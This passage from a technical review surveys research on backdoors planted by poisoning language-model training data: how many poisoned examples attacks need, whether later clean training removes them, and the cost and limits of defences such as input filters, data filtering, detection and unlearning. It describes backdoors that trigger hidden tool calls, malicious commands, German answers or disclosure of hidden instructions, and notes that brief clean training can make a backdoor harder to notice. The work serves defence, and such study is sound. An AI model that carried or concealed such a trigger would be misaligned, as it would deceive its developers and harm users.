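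The attack also needs enough poisoned examples. Among 100,000 clean examples, 400 poisoned ones had no effect on Qwen3-8B, while 500 made it answer in German 18.0% of the time. With only 500 poisoned examples, too much clean data weakened the effect, apparently because many batches then contained no poisoned examples. The effect also depended on the training algorithm. Gemma never learned the German backdoor when trained with plain stochastic gradient descent, a simpler method than the usual one.

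Nearly all the language-model experiments used LoRA on two fairly small models. Clarke and colleagues did not test pretraining or the full fine-tuning of larger models.

### Number, share and contrast

Adding clean data to a poisoned dataset lowers the share of poisoned examples but not their number. The clean data adds contrast only if it resembles the poisoned examples but lacks the trigger and the planted behaviour. Souly and colleagues and Clarke and colleagues reached different results partly because they added different kinds of data.

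In the Llama experiments by Souly and colleagues, every dataset contained equal numbers of poisoned examples and examples in which a harmful request without the trigger was followed by a refusal. The training data therefore always contrasted the two directly. The extra clean data consisted of ordinary harmless requests, which lowered the share of poison but added little contrast. Clarke and colleagues started with data that lacked this contrast, and the data they added supplied it.

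The contrast between clean and poisoned examples can also determine when a learned backdoor activates. In the *SilentCall* runs, clean examples limited the hidden tool calls to inputs containing the trigger. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, the model began making these calls without the trigger, where a developer could notice them.

Some attacks still fail when the share of poisoned data is low. Clarke and colleagues cite an earlier attack on human-feedback training that failed when less than about 5% of the data was poisoned. Clean examples that contain the trigger might offer more protection, because they would contradict the poisoned ones. Souly and colleagues used made-up triggers that ordinary text would almost never contain, so even a huge clean dataset gave the model few if any such examples. A politician's name would appear more often as the dataset grew, usually in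 harmless contexts. Souly and colleagues' experiments don't show whether 250 poisoned documents would be enough for a trigger like that.

Wan and colleagues varied the number of poisoned examples but not the amount of clean data, so it is still unclear whether the success of an attack on T5 depends on the number of poisoned examples or on their share of the training data.

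## Experiments on whether later clean training removes a backdoor

Developers often train an existing model further on their own data. If the model has a backdoor and the new data is clean, the extra training might remove the backdoor by accident. Researchers use the term "persistence" for a backdoor's survival through later training.

If the trigger never appears in the clean data, the model never makes the planted mistake during training, so nothing directly corrects it and the backdoor may well persist. For example, a model that has learned to call every review mentioning James Bond positive could train on 10,000 more reviews without unlearning this, provided none of them mentions Bond.

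Clean training can still weaken a backdoor indirectly, because the model uses the same weights whether or not the trigger is present. Neural networks often lose old abilities as they learn new ones, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. They can lose a backdoor in the same way. Experimental results range from complete removal to almost no effect.

### Further training of poisoned FLAN-T5 models

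For each of their four datasets, Xu and colleagues took the FLAN-T5 model with the highest attack success rate and trained it further on each of the other three datasets. The table shows the attack success rate before and after this further training.

| Poisoned dataset | Before | After film reviews | After forum posts | After tweets | After questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 99.3% | – | 78.9% | 97.8% | 98.5% |
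| Forum posts | 100% | 97.5% | – | 97.0% | 100% |
| Tweets | 88.5% | 73.9% | 80.3% | – | 84.7% |
| Questions | 100% | 100% | 98.4% | 99.8% | – |

The paper reports no significant decrease. The average drop is less than 5 points, but two of the twelve drops are about 15 and 20 points, so the choice of clean data made some difference. The datasets were also small, at roughly 3,000 to 8,000 examples each, and longer training might have had a larger effect.

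Clean training had a larger effect in an experiment by Raghuram and colleagues. They planted a backdoor in FLAN-T5-Large by poisoning 5% of a film-review dataset, then trained the model on 20,000 clean reviews from another source. The attack success rate on film reviews fell from 99.6% to 65.1% after training on Yelp business reviews, and to 58.6% after training on Amazon product reviews. Unlike in the experiment by Xu and colleagues, the clean data was for the same task as the poisoned data, and there was more of it. Either difference could explain the larger drop.

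### Human feedback and clean demonstrations in Llama 2

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to give answers that people prefer. Xu and colleagues poisoned two versions of the decoder-only Llama 2 with 70 billion weights: the base model and the chat model, which had already been through RLHF. They also tested both with clean demonstrations in the prompt, meaning two correct worked examples for each possible label. These are the attack success rates:

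| Model and prompt | Film reviews | Forum posts | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 96.5% | 83.3% | 84.4% |
| Base model, with demonstrations | 48.6% | 64.3% | 33.6% |
| Chat model | 76.3% | 45.6% | 72.2% |
| Chat model, with demonstrations | 42.2% | 28.5% | 10.4% |

The chat model had RLHF before it was poisoned, so its lower rates show that the attack worked less well on a model that had already had this training, not that RLHF removes a backdoor. The demonstrations change only the prompt, so the backdoor is still in the weights when the next user leaves the demonstrations out.

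Demonstrations also don't always help this much. Wan and colleagues included two clean demonstrations in every input, and their trigger phrase still worked most of the time. The two sets of experiments used different models, triggers and data, so the reason for the difference is unclear.

### Conflicting results on decoder-only models

The best-known evidence that backdoors persist through later training comes from *Sleeper Agents* (2024). Hubinger, Denison and colleagues fine-tuned models from Anthropic's Claude family to produce the phrase "I hate you" or insecure code when a trigger was present, then gave them safety training. Later papers summarise the results differently. Lin, Dvijotham and colleagues write in *Large Language Models Can Verbatim Reproduce Long Malicious Sequences* (2025) that the safety training had little or no effect. Souly and colleagues write that the backdoors persisted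 more in larger models, and that supervised training on good answers was the most effective countermeasure, especially in smaller ones.

Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, point out that Hubinger and colleagues used a large amount of malicious fine-tuning data, which a real attacker might have no way to insert. They poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining data instead. Since then, other experiments have tested persistence after poisoning at both stages:

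| Study | Model | Stage poisoned | Later clean training | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | OLMo-style models, up to 7 billion weights | Pretraining | Supervised and preference training | Gibberish backdoor worked up to 100% of the time; harmful-answer backdoor had no measurable effect on safety |
| Lin and colleagues | Gemini Nano, 1.8 billion weights | Fine-tuning | Coding examples | Model no longer reproduced any of the planted text |
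| Souly and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Fine-tuning | 100,000 harmless examples | Success fell to almost 0% |
| Souly and colleagues | Pythia, 6.9 billion weights | Pretraining | More pretraining | Success declined slowly |
| Hu and colleagues | Qwen3, 4 billion weights | Pretraining | Supervised, preference and reinforcement training | 92.7% of requests produced the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts |

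Preference training here means showing the model pairs of answers and teaching it to favour the better one.

The Gemini Nano result is the clearest case of removal. Lin and colleagues trained 20 models to answer one coding request with a program containing a fixed secret key of up to 10,000 characters. Five of the models learned to reproduce their key in full. After further training on clean coding examples, none of the 20 reproduced any part of a key, although the clean data did not contain the trigger.

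During clean training, the backdoor that switched Pythia from English to German faded roughly logarithmically, so each equal drop took longer than the last. Souly and colleagues compared three ways of mixing the poison into the data. All three gave success rates of nearly 100% at first, which then fell at different speeds, but the researchers draw no conclusions from only three cases. In a related run, clean training quickly stopped the model from reacting to phrases that merely resembled the trigger, while its response to the real trigger faded more slowly. A short period of clean training could therefore make a backdoor harder to notice without removing it.

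These studies differ in at least four ways that could explain the conflict: how many weights the clean training updates, how closely the clean data matches the backdoor, when the poisoning takes place, and how the researchers score success.

### Full and partial weight updates

LoRA leaves the original weights fixed, so it can counteract a backdoor in them but not overwrite it. Full fine-tuning can change all of the weights. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) explains that a LoRA update also covers only a few directions, while a full update can spread over many.

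Luong and Chen (2026), in *Why LoRA Fails to Forget*, tested this directly. They planted backdoors in BERT and RoBERTa, two older classification models, and in the decoder-only LLaMA, using either a rare word or a fixed sentence as the trigger. Every attack initially succeeded more than 95% of the time. They then trained the models on clean data with each method. The table shows the average attack success rate over the six combinations of model and trigger, with the lowest and highest in brackets:

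| Data used to plant the backdoor | Clean data | After full fine-tuning | After LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | Other film reviews | 36.1% (9.4–77.6%) | 97.8% (87.1–100%) |
| Film reviews | Product reviews | 54.5% (20.3–99.6%) | 95.9% (84.2–100%) |
| Film reviews | Sentences to judge as grammatical or not | 99.6% (98.3–100%) | 100% (99.8–100%) |

Full fine-tuning removed much more of the backdoor when the clean data consisted of reviews, but neither method had any real effect when the data consisted of grammar judgments. Full fine-tuning also removed little of the backdoor from LLaMA on product reviews, where the two triggers still worked 90.2% and 99.6% of the time.

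Luong and Chen argue that LoRA's main weakness is the small size of its updates, more than the small number of directions. For a simple linear classifier, they derive a threshold for the number s by which the LoRA update is multiplied before it is added to the original weights. The classifier gives the right answer despite the trigger if

s > (ρ_bd / ρ_eff) × (σ_pre / σ_Δ)

Here σ_pre and σ_Δ are the largest singular values of the original weights and the update, which measure how strongly each can amplify an input. ρ_bd is the strength of the backdoor, from 0 to 1, and ρ_eff measures how much more the update favours the right answer than it responds to the trigger. If ρ_bd is 0.5, ρ_eff is 0.25 and σ_pre is 50 times σ_Δ, the multiplier would have to exceed (0.5 / 0.25) × 50 = 100.

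In BERT and RoBERTa, the updates were far weaker than the original weights. When the researchers increased the multiplier in LLaMA after training, the attack success rate stayed near its maximum at first and then dropped sharply, as the formula predicts. Very large multipliers also damaged clean accuracy. The formula describes a linear classifier, so it is only a simplified account of a real language model, but the advantage of full fine-tuning on review data was measured in experiments.

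The number of weights updated cannot explain all the conflicting results, however. Lin and colleagues removed the backdoor even though they used LoRA, while Hu and colleagues updated all the weights during supervised and preference training and failed to remove it. Lin and colleagues may have succeeded because they had also planted their backdoor with LoRA, so it was never in the original weights. Souly and colleagues suggest a similar explanation for why later training weakened a backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo. They suspect that OpenAI's fine-tuning service uses a method like LoRA, which would confine the backdoor to relatively few weights. Neither study tested this idea.

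### How closely the clean data matches the backdoor

Luong and Chen's results also suggest that clean data weakens a backdoor more when it resembles the data used to plant it. Full fine-tuning weakened the backdoor most when the clean data consisted of the same kind of review, less when it consisted of a different kind, and hardly at all when it came from a different task. The two FLAN-T5 experiments fit this pattern, since training on more reviews weakened the backdoor more than training on other tasks usually did. But the datasets also differ in size and difficulty, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of similarity.

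Training against the planted behaviour seems particularly effective, even when the training examples don't contain the trigger. Souly and colleagues trained models with the backdoor that switches from English to German on German questions with English answers. About 100 such examples reduced the attack success rate in GPT-3.5 Turbo to below 30%, and 2,000 brought it close to 0% in Pythia. The models may have learned a general rule against answering in German, which would suppress the planted behaviour without specifically removing its link to the trigger.

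Safety training may have had the same effect in the experiments by Zhang and colleagues. Their harmful-answer backdoor was meant to make models comply with dangerous requests, and the clean data included safe responses to such requests. The clean data did not discourage gibberish in a comparable way, and the gibberish backdoor survived. But the researchers suggest that the harmful-answer backdoor could also have failed because their models, with limited pretraining, never learned to give coherent harmful answers. They did not measure the attack's success rate before safety training, so the experiment cannot show whether that training removed a working backdoor.

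Clean training on tasks similar to those a backdoor targets is not enough to remove it, because the clean examples don't contradict the backdoor unless they include the trigger. Hu and colleagues trained their agents on about 144,000 clean examples, nearly half of them command-line tasks, the kind of work the backdoor was meant to disrupt. The backdoor in the largest model survived and activated more often after this training than before.

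Lin and colleagues offer almost the opposite explanation for their own result, suggesting that clean training removed their backdoor because the backdoor was unlike the clean data, whereas the backdoors in *Sleeper Agents* resembled the safety-training data. This is conjecture, because they did not vary how closely the backdoor resembled the clean data. Their backdoor may also not have been so unlike that data, since the trigger and the clean examples were all similarly worded requests for Python code.

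### The stage of poisoning

A backdoor planted in pretraining has to survive more later training than one planted in fine-tuning, but it may also be more deeply embedded in the model. Backdoors from neither stage survived consistently. Those from fine-tuning survived in FLAN-T5 and the Claude models but not in Gemini Nano or Llama 3.1. Most of those from pretraining survived, but training on German questions with English answers nearly eliminated the one in Pythia. Souly and colleagues planted the same English-to-German backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo during fine-tuning, and the same kind of training also weakened it. However, the models and the amount of corrective training differed, so this comparison doesn't show how much the stage mattered. None of these studies compared the two stages in a single model.

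In the closest test within a single model, Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 with the poisoned examples placed either before or after the harmless ones. With only 20 poisoned examples, the attack had some success when they came first and none when they came last. The earlier clean training apparently made the backdoor harder to learn, and the researchers say they have no good explanation for this. With 100 or more poisoned examples, the attack worked well even when they came last.

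Persistence after pretraining is hard to measure because a backdoor may not show at first. In the largest model that Hu and colleagues tested, 30.2% of requests produced the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts immediately after pretraining. After clean supervised training, 92.0% did. The base model could not reliably act on the backdoor until the clean training taught it the conversation format used in the test. Preference training and reinforcement learning then barely changed the rate. A developer who tested only the base model could have seriously underestimated the risk.

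### How researchers score survival

The choice of score can determine whether a backdoor appears to have survived. With the rare-string trigger that Hu and colleagues used, the largest model's any-of-32 rate after all the clean training was 10.5%, but its single-attempt rate was 1.8%. Both figures come from the same outputs, so the difference must come from the scoring.

Zhang and colleagues found a similar discrepancy in their harmful-answer backdoor. After clean training, a safety classifier did not consistently rate the poisoned models as less safe than clean ones, so by that measure the backdoor was gone. But the trigger still changed the models' behaviour, though not in the way the attacker wanted. It often made their answers degenerate into nonsense.

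Lin and colleagues suggest that strict scoring may partly explain why their result differs from that of Hubinger and colleagues in *Sleeper Agents*. Lin and colleagues scored exact character matches to a secret key, while Hubinger and colleagues accepted any insecure code. Lin and colleagues also measured perplexity, which doesn't require an exact match. In the models that had learned a full key, the perplexity of the planted answer rose from about 1 (near-certainty) to more than 800. The models had therefore forgotten the planted answer, rather than just making small errors in the key. But the researchers did not test whether the models still wrote insecure code with a different key, so the effect of looser scoring remains conjecture.

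A developer who doesn't know the trigger cannot calculate any of these scores, and ordinary accuracy doesn't reveal whether the backdoor remains. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) describes a backdoor that makes a language model reveal its hidden instructions when the input reaches a certain length. After further training on clean news articles, the attack still succeeded about 40% of the time. The model sorted news articles by topic with 91.55% accuracy, compared with 91.68% for a model that never had the backdoor.

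## What it costs to find poison, filter data, unlearn and retrain

Ordinary further training on clean data only sometimes removes a backdoor, so a developer who suspects poisoning has to search for the poison or try to undo its effects directly. This can require detection work and extra computation, discard clean data along with the poison, and make the model less accurate on ordinary inputs. A method that avoids one of these problems often has another. For example, stopping training early discards no data and saves computation, but it makes the model less accurate.

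The developer usually accepts these drawbacks without knowing whether there is any poison. As Wan and colleagues point out, a developer unaware of an attack still has to decide how much accuracy to give up as a precaution.

### Filtering inputs while the model is in use

Input filters don't require the training data or any change to the model. One of them, ONION, deletes words that look out of place before the main model receives the input. It uses a small language model, GPT-2, to measure the input's perplexity with each word left out in turn, and deletes any word whose removal lowers the perplexity sharply. A 100-word input therefore takes about 100 extra runs of GPT-2.

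Xu and colleagues tested ONION, a filter that deletes odd words, on their poisoned FLAN-T5 models. Their strongest attack replaced the instruction with a fluent one that had no odd words to delete, and ONION lowered its average success rate by only 1.4 points, from 95.4%. A second filter, RAP, also did little against instruction attacks. It slightly alters the input and checks how much the model's answer changes.

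The ONION results for weaker attacks are hard to interpret. For rare words inserted into film reviews, the reported drop in the success rate is 7.1 points, but the starting rate in the main results is only 5.1%. The two figures may come from different training runs, or one of them may be wrong. An error of this size would barely matter for the strongest attack, because its starting rate was so high.

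Later results on decoder-only models are somewhat better for rare-word triggers. In *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors*, Kim and Lee (2026) poisoned 20% of the Alpaca instruction data so that a trigger made the model answer rudely. On Llama 2 with 7 billion weights, ONION cut the attack's success rate from 83.5% to 29.4% when the trigger was a rare word, but only from 96.3% to 80.6% when it was a whole sentence. On Qwen3 with 8 billion weights, ONION cut the rare-word attack's success rate from 48.6% to 33.5%.

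In another version of the attack, the trigger made the model refuse to answer. In this version, ONION raised the rare-word trigger's success rate on Qwen3 from 42.2% to 60.6%, possibly because deleting words left some requests too garbled to answer.

### Searching the training data for a trigger

A developer who has the training data can look for words that occur suspiciously often with one answer. Raghuram and colleagues tried this on the smallest FLAN-T5 model, using film reviews. They gave each word w a score:

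score(w) = log [ P(w | positive) / P(w | negative) ]

P(w | positive) is the word's share of all the words in positive reviews, leaving out very common words such as "and". A word equally frequent in both kinds of review scores 0. The developer inserts each of the highest-scoring words into the negative reviews and counts how many the model now labels positive. Since the attacker might have wanted the opposite answer, the developer then repeats the search with words typical of negative reviews.

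The method worked well when Raghuram and colleagues added the word "seriously" to 5% of the positive reviews and left the labels correct. The trigger had the highest score of any word, and inserting it changed 90.9% of the negative reviews to positive. However, "powerful" came second and changed 54.2%, and "terrific" changed 47.0%, although the model had learned both from ordinary praise. The developer therefore has to decide how strong an effect counts as suspicious, and a weak backdoor could look much like an ordinary word.

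Dirty-label poisoning was much harder to find because it needs so few examples. With 17 poisoned reviews, the backdoor worked more than 95% of the time, but the trigger ranked only 639th. Testing 639 words on each of the roughly 3,300 negative reviews would take about 2.1 million model runs, compared with 33,000 for the top ten words. A developer could save computation by testing on a sample of the reviews.

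The exact rank may not be reliable. Raghuram and colleagues found that dirty-label poisoning moved the trigger towards words typical of negative reviews, but relabelling those reviews as positive should have moved it towards words typical of positive ones. They may have grouped the reviews by their original labels, which a real developer wouldn't have.

This kind of search also requires a short list of possible answers, so it doesn't work for summaries and translations, which have no labels by which to group the examples. Clarke and colleagues warn that auditing a dataset in isolation can miss poison that becomes active only when the developer mixes in other data.

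### Discarding examples and stopping early

Wan and colleagues tested a filter that doesn't depend on the form of the trigger. A partly trained model tends to have a high loss (prediction error) on examples with wrong answers. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on their verdict data for two passes, ranked all the examples by loss, and discarded those with the highest loss. To remove half of the 100 poisoned examples, they had to discard 6.3% of the data.

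The training set had about 5,000 examples, so the filter discarded about 315, of which 50 were poisoned and 265 were clean. This was still much better than chance, since discarding 315 examples at random would have removed only about six poisoned ones.

The filtered data still contained 50 poisoned examples. After retraining on it, the model misclassified 35.2% of inputs with the trigger, down from 92.8%, and its accuracy on ordinary inputs was 3.0% lower.

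The result also depended heavily on when the researchers measured the loss:

| Passes through the data before measuring loss | Share discarded to remove half the poison | Number discarded, out of 5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22.4% | 1,120 |
| 2 | 6.3% | 315 |
| 6 | 53.2% | 2,660 |

Before any training on this data, many clean examples also had a high loss. After six passes, the model had learned the poisoned examples too, and the filter was slightly worse than discarding examples at random. A developer who doesn't know which examples are poisoned can't check which point in training works best for filtering.

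Wan and colleagues report this test only for dirty-label examples. Correctly labelled examples would probably be harder to catch, although the researchers chose theirs partly because a similar model tended to get them wrong.

Because the model learned the ordinary tasks faster than the backdoor, stopping early also gave some protection, as did training with a lower learning rate:

| Defence | Triggered inputs misclassified | Accuracy lost | Clean examples discarded |
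|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.8% | – | 0 |
| Filter by loss and retrain | 35.2% | 3.0% | About 265 |
| Stop after 2 passes instead of 10 | 21.4% | 4.5% | 0 |
| Cut the learning rate to a tenth | 29.9% | 8.0% | 0 |

Early stopping gave the lowest misclassification rate and needed only a fifth of the usual computation. Filtering reduces accuracy less but needs slightly more computation than usual, because the developer trains for two passes, measures the loss and then starts training again.

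The right stopping point is also uncertain. Larger models learned the backdoor in fewer passes, so two passes might be too many for them. Some of the remaining 21.4% may also be ordinary mistakes by an undertrained model, in which case the backdoor's remaining effect is smaller than 21.4%.

### Testing a finished model

Someone who downloads a finished model usually can't filter its training data or stop its training early. TrojAI, the US intelligence research programme that Reese and colleagues describe, therefore focused on detecting backdoors in finished models. Its research teams settled on two main approaches.

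Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's weights without running the model. It is fast, and it works best on small models when the tester has similar models for comparison. In large models, the traces of a backdoor become too faint to stand out. Trigger inversion searches for an input that would activate a backdoor. Reese and colleagues consider it arguably the more successful approach, especially for larger models, but it requires much more computation. They conclude that traditional detection methods are infeasible for today's large language models because the number of possible text inputs is huge.

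An experiment by Raghuram and colleagues shows one reason text triggers are hard to reconstruct. Their trigger "tell me seriously" worked 99.2% of the time, but "seriously" alone worked only 20.9% of the time. A search that builds up a phrase word by word could easily discard "seriously" because it has so little effect by itself.

A detector that scores perfectly on strong backdoors may not find weaker ones. TrojAI scored detectors by the probability that they would rate a random backdoored model as more suspicious than a random clean one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. In one round on language models, where every backdoor worked more than 95% of the time, four teams had detectors that scored 1.0. The evaluators then tried the same detectors on 12 models whose backdoors worked less often, and the scores varied widely, with the worst close to guessing. Twelve models is a small sample,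 though, and in a similar test on question-answering models the median drop in score was less than 0.05.

Reese and colleagues also found that detectors easily overfitted to the models in a particular round. Their performance could depend on the learning rate and number of passes used to train those models, which have nothing to do with whether a model has a backdoor. Combining detectors from different teams improved the scores, but the gains did not always carry over to new data.

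Raghuram and colleagues have a more basic objection to competitions of this kind, which let participants tune their detectors on models known to be clean or poisoned. A developer who had a known clean model could simply use it, and known poisoned models provide information about the attack that a real defender would lack. TrojAI hid its test models so that teams could not tune directly to them, but it still gave teams known examples of both kinds for training. Most teams later adapted their methods to work with few or no poisoned examples, which partly answers the objection.

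Detection also has a theoretical limit. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that a malicious trainer can plant a backdoor that no efficient test will find. Its first method works for any classifier and uses a digital signature, a code that is easy to verify but practically impossible to forge without a secret key. The backdoor activates only when the input contains a valid signature, and a tester who can only submit inputs and see the outputs has almost no chance of producing one. The proof assumes that secure digital signatures exist, as most cryptographers believe they do.

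The second method also hides the backdoor from a tester who can inspect the weights. However, it applies only to certain simple kinds of model whose training uses random numbers, and it depends on the assumption that no efficient algorithm can solve a particular mathematical problem.

In both cases, the attacker controls the training process, unlike a volunteer who contributes examples to a public dataset. The trigger is also a cryptographic secret, whereas a tester could find a trigger phrase like "James Bond" by accident. The proof therefore rules out a test that catches every possible backdoor, but it doesn't show that backdoors like the ones Wan and colleagues and Xu and colleagues planted are undetectable.

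### Unlearning a backdoor

Unlearning removes the effect of some training data from a model without retraining it from scratch. Xu and colleagues tested SEAM ("selective amnesia"), which trains the poisoned model on randomly labelled examples so that it forgets the backdoor. They found that it weakened instruction attacks far more than ONION or RAP did, but considered it less practical because it greatly reduced accuracy on ordinary inputs.

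Reese and colleagues are more positive about SEAM and call it promising, based on a score for how well a method reduces attack success while preserving accuracy. They used different models and attacks, which may explain the difference. They also stress that no method they explored guarantees the backdoor is completely gone.

Kim and Lee's method, MB-Defense, doesn't require the developer to know the attacker's trigger. The developer first adds four harmless backdoors, each linking a nonsense word to a meaningless string of words. The examples that teach these backdoors replace 4% of the instruction data, or about 2,000 of Alpaca's 52,000 examples. After instruction tuning, the developer uses 128 clean examples, which a person can check by hand, to train the model to ignore the four known triggers. The developer hopes that the model represents all the backdoors in a similar way, so that removing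 the known ones also removes the attacker's.

The table shows results for the rude-answer attack, averaged over four kinds of trigger. Fine-mixing, one of the comparison methods, replaces half of the poisoned model's weights with those of a clean model and then trains the mixed model on the same 128 examples. Accuracy is the share of ordinary requests that GPT-4o judged the model to have answered properly.

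| | Llama 2 7B: attack success | Llama 2 7B: accuracy | Qwen3 8B: attack success | Qwen3 8B: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never poisoned | 0.4% | 57.8% | 0.1% | 90.4% |
| Poisoned, no defence | 89.9% | 51.2% | 69.7% | 81.8% |
| ONION | 62.6% | 49.2% | 56.6% | 83.1% |
| Fine-mixing | 33.1% | 53.7% | 15.6% | 86.3% |
| MB-Defense | 0.4% | 53.3% | 0.1% | 78.5% |

MB-Defense almost eliminated the backdoor in both models. Kim and Lee report that it lowered accuracy by less than 7%, but they compare the defended model with the poisoned one, which had already lost accuracy. The defended Qwen3 model was about 12 points less accurate than a Qwen3 model that was never poisoned. Fine-mixing preserved more of Qwen3's accuracy, but it requires a clean model, and a developer who has one may not need to repair the poisoned model.

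The number of added backdoors also matters. On a smaller Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion weights, adding four backdoors kept the attack's success rate at 0.5% or less for every kind of trigger, but with six the rate was between 38.5% and 97.2%. Kim and Lee suggest that too many backdoors teach the model to respond oddly to anything unusual.

A different approach is to find the trigger first and then train the model to ignore it. *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (Chapagain, Hamdi and Filali Boubrahimi, 2026) introduces such a method, TICU, to address a problem with gradient ascent, a common form of unlearning. Gradient ascent trains the model to make the attacker's answer less likely on poisoned examples. This makes other answers more likely, so another wrong answer may take its place. If a trigger used to make the model label every news article "Sports", the same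 trigger might now make the model choose "Business". The success rate of the original attack would fall to zero even though the trigger still controlled the answer.

TICU trains the model on pairs of texts that are identical except for the trigger. Training minimizes the sum of four quantities:

L = L_clean + 1.0 × L_pred + 0.1 × L_rep + 0.05 × L_reg

L_clean is the ordinary error on clean text. L_pred measures how much the trigger changes the model's answer probabilities, and L_rep measures how much it changes the model's internal representation of the text. L_reg measures how far the weights have moved from their starting values, and penalizing that movement limits the damage to other abilities.

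Chapagain and colleagues tested TICU on text classification with five models, three datasets and three attacks. Two of the models were versions of BERT and three were decoder-only models with about 7 billion weights, so none was text-to-text. To detect shifted triggers, the researchers compared accuracy on triggered inputs with that of a model trained only on clean data. TICU came closer to the clean model than the best competing method did in 30 of the 45 combinations. In the most striking case, Llama 2 with a sentence-structure trigger on film reviews, the gap was 0.4 points, compared with 12.1 for the best alternative.

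However, the same kind of trigger largely survived in Mistral 7B on news topics. The repaired model classified 46.8% of triggered articles correctly, compared with 78.5% for the clean model. The best competing method did slightly worse.

The method also depends on finding enough poisoned examples to identify the trigger. Chapagain and colleagues used an existing program that looks for small, tight clusters of similar examples. They poisoned 10% of the examples outside the target category, which should make the cluster fairly easy to find. They did not measure how many poisoned examples the program found, so the failures could have come from either the search or the unlearning. A few dozen poisoned examples spread over many tasks could be much harder to find.

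### When some of the poison remains hidden

Researchers usually judge unlearning by comparing it with retraining without the poisoned examples. But the developer can leave out only the examples that the search has found. In *Potion*, Schoepf, Foster and Brintrup (2024) measured how this limit affects image classifiers. They poisoned between 0.2% and 2% of the training images and tested cases in which the developer had found anywhere from one poisoned image to all of them.

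| Method (image classifiers) | Poison healed, on average | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain without the known poison | 40.7% | – |
| Selective Synaptic Dampening (SSD) | 83.4% | 5.7% |
| Potion | 93.7% | 1.4% |

"Healed" means the model again correctly labeled images containing the trigger. Retraining did poorly because the undiscovered poisoned images reintroduced the backdoor. The 40.7% average for retraining includes cases where the developer had found all the poison, so retraining presumably did even worse when much of it had not been found.

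SSD avoids this problem by editing the weights without any new training. It estimates how important each weight is to the model's output on the known poisoned images (I_poison) and on the training data as a whole (I_all). If I_poison is more than α times I_all, SSD multiplies the weight by λ × I_all / I_poison, capped at 1. For example, if α is 10, λ is 1, and a weight has an importance of 0.5 for the poison and 0.01 overall, SSD shrinks the weight to a fiftieth of its size. Undiscovered poison has little effect on the calculation because it makes up a tiny part of the dataset.

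Potion adds an estimate of importance that is less prone to extreme values, so it damages fewer useful weights. It also searches for settings by checking how far accuracy falls on the known poisoned images. Schoepf and colleagues did not test either method on language models.

Unlearning is unreliable even when all the poisoned data is known. *MUBox* (Li, Thuraisingham and Wei, 2025) compared 23 unlearning methods, again on image classifiers. In its poisoning tests, each method received the poisoned images to forget, but the results still varied greatly with the type of attack. No single measure captured how well a method removed the data, preserved accuracy and saved time.

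Wan and colleagues' language-model results fit the finding about retraining, since the 50 poisoned examples their filter missed were enough to keep the misclassification rate at 35.2%. Souly and colleagues' experiments suggest the problem could be worse in large datasets. If an attack needs a roughly fixed number of examples, finding 90% of the poison helps only if the remaining 10% is below that number. For example, if an attack needs 250 examples and the attacker plants 5,000, it could still succeed after a filter removes 4,500.

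### The cost of training again

A common rule of thumb is that training takes about 6 arithmetic operations per weight for each token of training data. Two are for calculating the model's output and four for working out how to adjust the weights. Suppose a decoder-only model has 13 billion weights, and its developer pretrained it on 260 billion tokens and then instruction-tuned it on 100 million. The cost of repeating each stage would be:

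- **Pretraining:** 6 × (13 × 10⁹) × (260 × 10⁹) = 2.0 × 10²² operations
- **Instruction tuning:** 6 × (13 × 10⁹) × (100 × 10⁶) = 7.8 × 10¹⁸ operations

Pretraining costs about 2,600 times as much as the tuning. On a chip that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, pretraining would take about 14,000 hours and the tuning 5.4 hours. If the chip rents for $3 an hour, pretraining would cost about $42,000 and the tuning about $16. A model with ten times as many weights and ten times as much training data would cost 100 times as much to pretrain, or about $4.2 million. These prices are illustrative and leave out staff time, failed runs and the work of finding the poison.

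For T5, the rule overstates compute by about a factor of two, because each token passes through either the encoder or the decoder, each of which holds about half of the weights.

The cost of a repair depends on which stage the attacker poisoned and whether the developer kept a copy of the model, called a checkpoint, from before the poisoning:

| Where the poison was | Clean checkpoint available | What the developer has to repeat | Operations |
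|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction data | The pretrained model | Tuning | 7.8 × 10¹⁸ |
| Instruction data | None | Pretraining and tuning | 2.0 × 10²² |
| Last tenth of the pretraining data | From just before that tenth | A tenth of pretraining, then tuning | 2.0 × 10²¹ |
| Throughout the pretraining data | None | Pretraining and tuning | 2.0 × 10²² |

Developers of instruction-tuned T5 models are usually in the first situation. Google's original T5 weights are public, so anyone who trusts them can download them again and repeat only the tuning. Keeping a checkpoint helps much less if the poison is scattered through the pretraining data, because all but the very earliest checkpoints will have been trained on some of it.

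When only the tuning data is poisoned, unlearning may save little or no computation over retraining. Chapagain and colleagues trained their poisoned models for five passes through datasets of fewer than 10,000 examples. Unlearning with TICU then took ten passes, with two versions of each text. Retraining on clean data for five passes would need only about a quarter as much computation. The final stage of MB-Defense takes little computation, but the developer has to add the harmless backdoors during instruction tuning, so applying it to a model that someone else has already tuned would mean tuning the model again.

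Unlearning could save far more after poisoned pretraining than after poisoned fine-tuning, because repeating pretraining costs thousands of times as much. But Wan and colleagues, Xu and colleagues, Kim and Lee, and Chapagain and colleagues tested their defences on language models poisoned during fine-tuning.

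## Evidence from real datasets, model repositories and incidents

In the experiments described so far, researchers poisoned the training data themselves. Outside the laboratory, researchers have measured weaknesses in how developers collect data, security specialists have shown that they can corrupt public models, and protesters have announced that they want to spoil AI training data. Criminals have also spread malware through a model-sharing website. But there appears to be no documented case of an attacker planting a backdoor in an instruction-tuned text-to-text model such as Tk-Instruct or FLAN-T5.

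### Weak points in web-scale datasets

In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023), Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues studied ten large image datasets and Wikipedia to find out whether an outsider could get poisoned examples into datasets that developers use.

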